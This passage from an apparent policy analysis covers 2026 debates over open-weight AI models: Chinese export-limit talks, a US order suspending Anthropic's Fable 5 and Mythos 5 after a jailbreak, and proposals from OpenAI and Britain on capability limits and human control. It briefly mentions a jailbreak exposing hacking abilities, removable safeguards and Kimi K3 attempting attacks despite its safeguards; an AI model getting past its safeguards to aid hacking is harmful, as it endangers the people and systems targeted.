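Anthropic's example may have contributed, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the models were also becoming more dangerous and any developer might have noticed that on its own. MiniMax reserved the restricted abilities for Chinese institutions, which looks more like a response to the Chinese government than an imitation of Anthropic.

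### China's debate over open weights

In July the Chinese government was already considering limits of its own. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. In *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, Hsiao (2026) saw this as similar to American policy, with both governments coming to treat their best models as strategic assets.

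Fear of misuse could lead to the same result. Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights. Uren also doubted that China's government, given its fondness for control, would long tolerate powerful hacking models with removable safeguards.

On July 17, President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, therefore disagrees with observers who concluded that China's policy on open-weight models was settled. Chinese regulations already commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis, and Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them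 for open-weight models.

The Chinese government let model releases continue through the autumn, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Webster says China's existing rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic hacking or biological weapons.

A Chinese ban on publishing the strongest weights, whatever its motive, would lengthen the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones far more than any American company's example could. People could still use the models they had already downloaded, and developers elsewhere could keep publishing. But most of the open-weight models that came close to the best closed ones in 2026 were Chinese, so those developers would probably take a while to catch up.

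### What the United States ordered in June

The American government's most forceful action of the year applied to closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied, but kept its other models available.

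The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found it. Fortune says the jailbreak exposed Mythos's hacking abilities, but Anthropic says it amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in some code, and that the demonstration found only minor, known flaws. Anthropic added that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too.

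Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the next day and published its weights three days after that. GLM-5.2 could not replace Mythos 5 at hacking, although the coincidence made the order look futile. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model from February. Foreign customers mainly lost help with ordinary work, which GLM-5.2 could partly replace.

In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It then lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 became available again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

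Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. Such a score might have prevented the dispute, which was largely about whether one jailbreak was serious enough to justify recalling a model.

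The government also told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. According to The Next Web, the White House then set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of certain closed models. The framework reportedly didn't cover open-weight models. This seems backwards, since a closed developer can still fix or withdraw a model after release. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese companies, but it could have covered American open-weight developers such as Reflection AI.

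CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models. It finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, and published its GLM-5.3 assessment 20 days after those weights came out. These results help defenders prepare, but they come too late to affect the release. The results of the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 came out before the weights did, so a government can test a model in time if the developer sells access first. The government would still need some way to persuade the developer to act on a bad result.

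The US government can put more direct pressure on Chinese developers through sanctions, trade blacklists and limits on computing power. Uren expected it to use some of these measures in July, mainly because of distillation. The measures might slow these developers down, but they don't reward a company for testing more or waiting longer. A developer has less reason to follow an American example if it faces the same sanctions however careful it is.

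### Limits proposed by OpenAI and Britain

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

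An agreement among closed developers alone would probably not last long. If they stopped at a limit while open-weight developers kept going, open-weight models would reach that limit after roughly the usual lag. The closed developers would then have to abandon the agreement or be overtaken. So open-weight developers would have to join too, but they would have the most to lose, because it is very hard to show that safeguards are adequate when any user can remove them.

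Anyone with the weights can measure perplexity, so outsiders could check an open-weight model without the developer's help. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 illustrates his first point. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench by training the same base model further, and there is little reason to think GLM-5.3 is much better at predicting ordinary text.

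In a proposal his office released the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

China belongs to the G20, so the compact has a better chance of reaching Chinese open-weight developers than an agreement among American companies does. Xi has also stressed human control, which gives the two governments some common ground. Of the four parts, independent checks would matter most for open weights if they took place before release. Disclosing incidents would help less, since a developer can't see what happens on other people's machines.

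The compact is still a proposal, though, and a government can endorse human control without limiting what anyone publishes. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

### Whether the warnings are self-serving

Companies that sell closed models would gain if governments restricted free competitors. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng says that a meaningful share of AI safety work now aims at "stoking fears to pursue regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies that asked for them. He accuses closed developers of lobbying harder because open-weight models have almost caught up. His main example is the breach of Hugging Face, where a closed developer's models did the damage and an open-weight model helped with the defence.

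There is some evidence of a commercial motive. Uren cites an anonymous source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. OpenAI's Dean Ball has written that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which is an objection to losing business at least as much as a warning about safety. Anthropic's critical study of GLM-5.3 was also about a competitor's product. Ng has a financial interest on the other side because he invests in new AI companies, which benefit from cheap models.

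But people with different interests have reported similar facts. Government testers in Britain and the United States found that open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in hacking ability, and that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Japan's institute confirmed the jump in GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code. Z.ai's and Moonshot's admissions that their own models are dangerous are even stronger evidence, because they help people who want to ban those models.

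In July, the same British and American government tests put Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm may be overstated. That interpretation was fair for Kimi K3 but doesn't apply well to GLM-5.3, which scored far higher on the same exploit test. CAISI is also part of a government competing with China, so its agreement with American companies supports the alarm less than Britain's or Japan's does.

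The testers have confirmed what the models can do and how easily people can misuse them. They haven't shown that banning open weights would do more good than harm, and companies' interests matter most on that question. When the June order took Anthropic's models offline, the company objected that other public models could already do what the jailbreak had demonstrated. Critics of restraint make the same argument about open-weight models, and it deserves equal consideration whichever company it helps.
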